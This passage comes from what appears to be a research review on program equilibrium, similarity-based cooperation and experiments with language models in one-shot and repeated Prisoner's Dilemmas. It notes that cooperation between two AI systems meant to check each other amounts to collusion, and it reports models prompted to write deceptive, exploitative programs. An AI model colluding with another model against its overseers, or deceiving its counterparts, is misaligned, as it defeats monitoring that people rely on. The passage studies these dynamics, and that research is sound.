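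- TitForTatBot copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with MirrorBot, a program that runs its own opponent against itself and copies the result.

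With full transparency, each program is certain which opponent it faces. Players can also choose their program at random, and the equilibria fall into three groups:

| What each player submits | Chance that both cooperate | Each player averages |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 100% | 2 |
| CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third, EBot a sixth | 61% | 1.5 |
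| DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot up to a third of the time | 0% | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. Without DupocBot, the other two cooperators, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, would be exploitable, because DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and OBot gets 3 from TitForTatBot. DefectBot and OBot both get nothing from DupocBot.

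Programs won't necessarily reach a cooperative equilibrium just because one exists, since mutual defection is an equilibrium too. Duclaux and colleagues therefore simulated populations of programs in which a program's share grows whenever it earns more than the average. They started 1,000 populations with random shares of the eight programs, and all ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every population. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot also survived in 955 of them, because the three programs all get 2 against each other and none can displace the others.

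This result depends somewhat on which programs are available. When Duclaux and colleagues added CupodTrollBot and a matching DupocTrollBot, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. DupocTrollBot helps DefectBot, because it defects against DupocBot and cooperates with everyone else. The results also assume that DupocBot can't find short enough proofs that DBot and EBot will cooperate with it. Whether it can depends on the open question about the length of consistency proofs. If it can, 95.9% of populations of the original eight programs reach full cooperation.

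### Signals about behaviour and signals about source

Duclaux and colleagues then made the beliefs less precise, using two measures of the distance between programs. The behavioural distance is the number of opponents, out of eight, against which two programs act differently. The source distance is the number of edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree (a diagram of its code's structure) into the other's, divided by the size of the larger tree.

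If the opponent is X, the belief assigns each candidate Y a probability proportional to e^(−d(X, Y)/T), where d is the distance and T sets the amount of blur. As T approaches zero, the probability of X approaches 1. When T is very large, all eight candidates are about equally likely.

For example, suppose DupocBot faces its own copy, and T is such that each extra behavioural difference makes a candidate a third as likely. DupocBot's belief is then:

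| Candidate | Differences from DupocBot | Probability | Would DupocBot cooperate with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 0 | 71.9% | yes |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 8.0% | yes |
| OBot | 2 | 8.0% | no |
| CupodBot | 2 | 8.0% | no |
| DefectBot | 3 | 2.7% | no |
| EBot | 4 | 0.9% | no |
| CooperateBot | 5 | 0.3% | yes |
| DBot | 5 | 0.3% | no |

The candidates it would cooperate with have a total probability of 80.2%. DupocBot therefore cooperates if its caution level is 0.8 and defects if it is 0.9.

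To compare the two kinds of signal, Duclaux and colleagues use a transparency scale from 0 to 1. It gives the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, or three yes-or-no answers, so a signal with transparency 0.14 removes about 0.42 bits. For each caution level, they looked for the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

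| Caution level | Transparency needed with behavioural signals | Transparency needed with source signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Source signals need less transparency than behavioural signals at caution levels up to 0.7, but more at 0.8 and 0.9. At a caution level of 1, a program has to cooperate with every candidate that has a nonzero probability. All eight candidates have one unless transparency is full, and only CooperateBot would cooperate with all of them.

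The same thresholds apply to the simulated populations. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, every population ends in mutual defection at transparency 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. The exceptions are three narrow ranges of low transparency, also with behavioural signals, where populations cycle without settling and both players cooperate in about a fifth of matches. Duclaux and colleagues see a use for such thresholds when two AI systems are supposed to check each other's work. Mutual cooperation in this game then stands for collusion, so whoever sets up the checks may want to keep transparency low.

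### What the transparency scale leaves out

A library other than these eight programs could have different thresholds. The thresholds also depend on the assumption about short proofs. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but it can also appear at low transparency and disappear at levels in between.

A more basic limit is that the scale measures how well a signal tells programs apart, while a player needs to know what the opponent will do. The source code of CooperateBot and DefectBot differs in a single label, yet they act differently against all eight opponents. DupocBot and CupodBot have the same tree with C and D exchanged, but act differently against only two. Confusing the first pair therefore does a player much more harm than confusing the second, and the scale doesn't reflect this. So it is risky to conclude from the table that either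 kind of signal is better in general.

The scale also understates how much information the programs receive. Every program is at distance zero from itself and at a positive distance from the other seven, so whenever transparency is above zero, the actual opponent is the most likely candidate, even if the belief is very blurred. A program that acted on the most likely candidate would then never mistake its opponent. The scale measures what could be learned from one candidate drawn at random from the belief, but the program has the whole belief. The thresholds therefore reflect the programs' rule of adding up probabilities and comparing the total with a caution level. Duclaux and colleagues mention other rules but don't test them.

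At low transparency, the programs defect because a switch by one program changes its opponent's belief too little to move the total past the opponent's caution level. The opponent could still detect any switch in principle, because no two of the eight programs produce the same belief.

### One number for how alike two players are

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studies players who see even less of each other. Each designer submits a policy, which observes only a number measuring how different the two policies are. This number depends on both players, whereas Duclaux's programs receive information only about the opponent.

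In the simplest example, each designer chooses a threshold, and her policy cooperates if the number it observes is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero and both policies always cooperate, so each player gets 2.

Suppose player 1 lowers her threshold to 0.9 so that she defects more often. The gap is now 0.1. Her policy cooperates if the noise is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time, and player 2's policy cooperates if the noise is at most 0.9. With the payoffs used here, player 1 gains 0.2 by cooperating less and loses 0.3 because player 2 also cooperates less, so her average payoff falls from 2 to 1.9. The deviation is detectable because she can defect more only by making the two policies less alike.

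Full cooperation is one equilibrium, but so is any shared threshold between 0 and 1, and so is any pair of thresholds at or below zero, where both players always defect. If both thresholds are 0.5, for instance, each player cooperates half the time. If one player raises her threshold alone, the gap between the thresholds widens and the other player defects more. The equilibria also depend on how the noise is distributed. If it follows a bell curve and cooperation gives the other player exactly twice what the cooperator gives up, the players can cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium.

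A folk theorem shows that, with the right measure of difference, players can sustain every outcome that gives each of them more than her threat point, the same outcomes that full transparency allows. The measure needs only two values, but the one in the proof is tailored to the intended policies. It returns 0 if both designers submit exactly those policies and 1 if either changes hers, much as CliqueBot checks for one particular text. For some uneven outcomes, it even counts a policy as different from its own copy.

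More natural measures narrow the choice of equilibrium. Suppose that no policy looks more similar to another than a copy does, that the measure treats both players alike, and that players learn nothing about the other policy from a high number. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on must then give both players the same payoff. Otherwise the player who gets less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. This avoids the uneven payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, such as 2.5 for one player and 0.5 for the other.

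The paper also tests whether neural networks can learn such policies. It uses a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma in which an action is a mathematical function and can be partly cooperative. If both players fully cooperate, each gets −1, and if both fully defect, each gets −5. The networks observe a noisy measure of how far apart their outputs are, so the signal is based on their behaviour. The networks take turns learning to do as well as possible against each other.

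Players that started from random networks generally ended in mutual defection, with an average of about −5.26 over 26 runs. In another 28 runs, each network first practised against its own copy and against random opponents, and learned to cooperate when the difference was small and defect when it was large. After this practice the networks cooperated almost fully, but they unlearned some of this when they trained against each other. They reached a partly cooperative equilibrium in 26 of the 28 runs, and the average over all 28 was about −2.77. Cooperation here depended on the initial practice, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce it by itself.

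### Telling language models how similar they are

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave language models a similarity score directly. They told nine models that their similarity to the other player was some percentage from 0 to 100, and asked each for its move in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They collected ten answers from each model at each score:

| Model | How often it cooperated |
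|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | never at 0% similarity and always at 100%, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | most often at 80% similarity, where it cooperated in 70% of answers, then falling back to never |
| GPT 5.4 mini | never |
| GPT-4o | sometimes at every score, slightly more often at higher ones |

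When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. The written reasoning suggests that the cooperators were mostly pursuing their own payoff. Many treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, as an EDT agent might. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as independent of its own and defected even when the score was 100%, as a CDT agent would.

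Kundu and colleagues describe this reasoning with a new kind of equilibrium. A player considering a change of action assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability b and otherwise not change. With the payoffs used here, switching from mutual cooperation to defection has an expected payoff of 3(1 − b), so cooperation is stable if b is at least one third. Mutual defection is stable only if b is at most one third. If b is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and if b is 1, players choose whatever would be best if everyone did it. The same one-third threshold applied earlier to an agent unsure whether her counterpart was a real twin or a near-twin whose move was fixed.

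The models don't seem to account for where the score comes from. Kundu and colleagues also based it on how two models answered sets of questions about moral dilemmas, science or personality, and the choice of questions barely affected cooperation. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

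A similarity score based on science questions stays the same if a designer trains her model to defect only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Her opponent may still cooperate because the score is high, but this cooperation isn't an equilibrium between designers, since she can deviate without being detected. When Kundu and colleagues let models judge similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning, the models cooperated more consistently. However, they systematically rated each other as highly similar, so their judgement is a doubtful safeguard.

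Kundu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) told agents whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended more on shared reasoning than on both players being the same model.

### Language models that write and read programs

A language model can also write a program for someone else's program to read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such code. Using 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they asked each model whether a given program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and replaced the programs' names with meaningless ones, and 84% of the time after they scrambled every name in the code. The models therefore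 weren't relying mainly on labels. Programs that made random choices were harder for them.

These answers concern the program's behaviour against one very simple opponent. A model could get them right without being able to predict how the program would treat anyone else, and could fail to detect a program that exploits everyone except constant cooperators.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. They ran each pairing ten times, with ten stages per run. At each stage, both models wrote a new program, and the programs played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or a coin-collecting game. The programs could read each other's source code while they played. Before writing the next program, each model could also see its opponent's previous program and the record of play.

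To find out whether the programs used their opponent's source code, the researchers traced how it flowed through each program's calculations. Programs used it most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, as the models stopped including code to analyse the opponent's source and instead wrote variants of tit for tat, which respond to earlier moves.

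The models kept responding to their opponents. GPT-4o, used as a judge, found that only 9.9% of the programs written after the first stage showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. The submitted programs came to rely on observed play, but the models that wrote them could still use the opponent's code between stages. Because the models saw both the old code and the record of play, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to their responses.

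The researchers also told some models to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive models wrote more programs meant to exploit or mislead, but did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulated population, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could be stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while plain payoff maximisers took over in the coin game.

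*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code, so that a policy can respond to what the code appears to do without a formal proof. *RevengeBench* (2026) instead hides the code. A learner watches an unknown program play against a pool of opponents, then has to write a working program that behaves the same way. Success depends on matching behaviour, so the learner's code can look nothing like the original. Some of the hidden programs are about 500 lines long.

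The ten-round games don't show whether language models would cooperate because of what they read in each other's source code. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without reading any source code, so a program loses little by ignoring its opponent's. A one-shot game has no earlier moves to copy, so a program that ignored its opponent's source code would have to treat every opponent alike.
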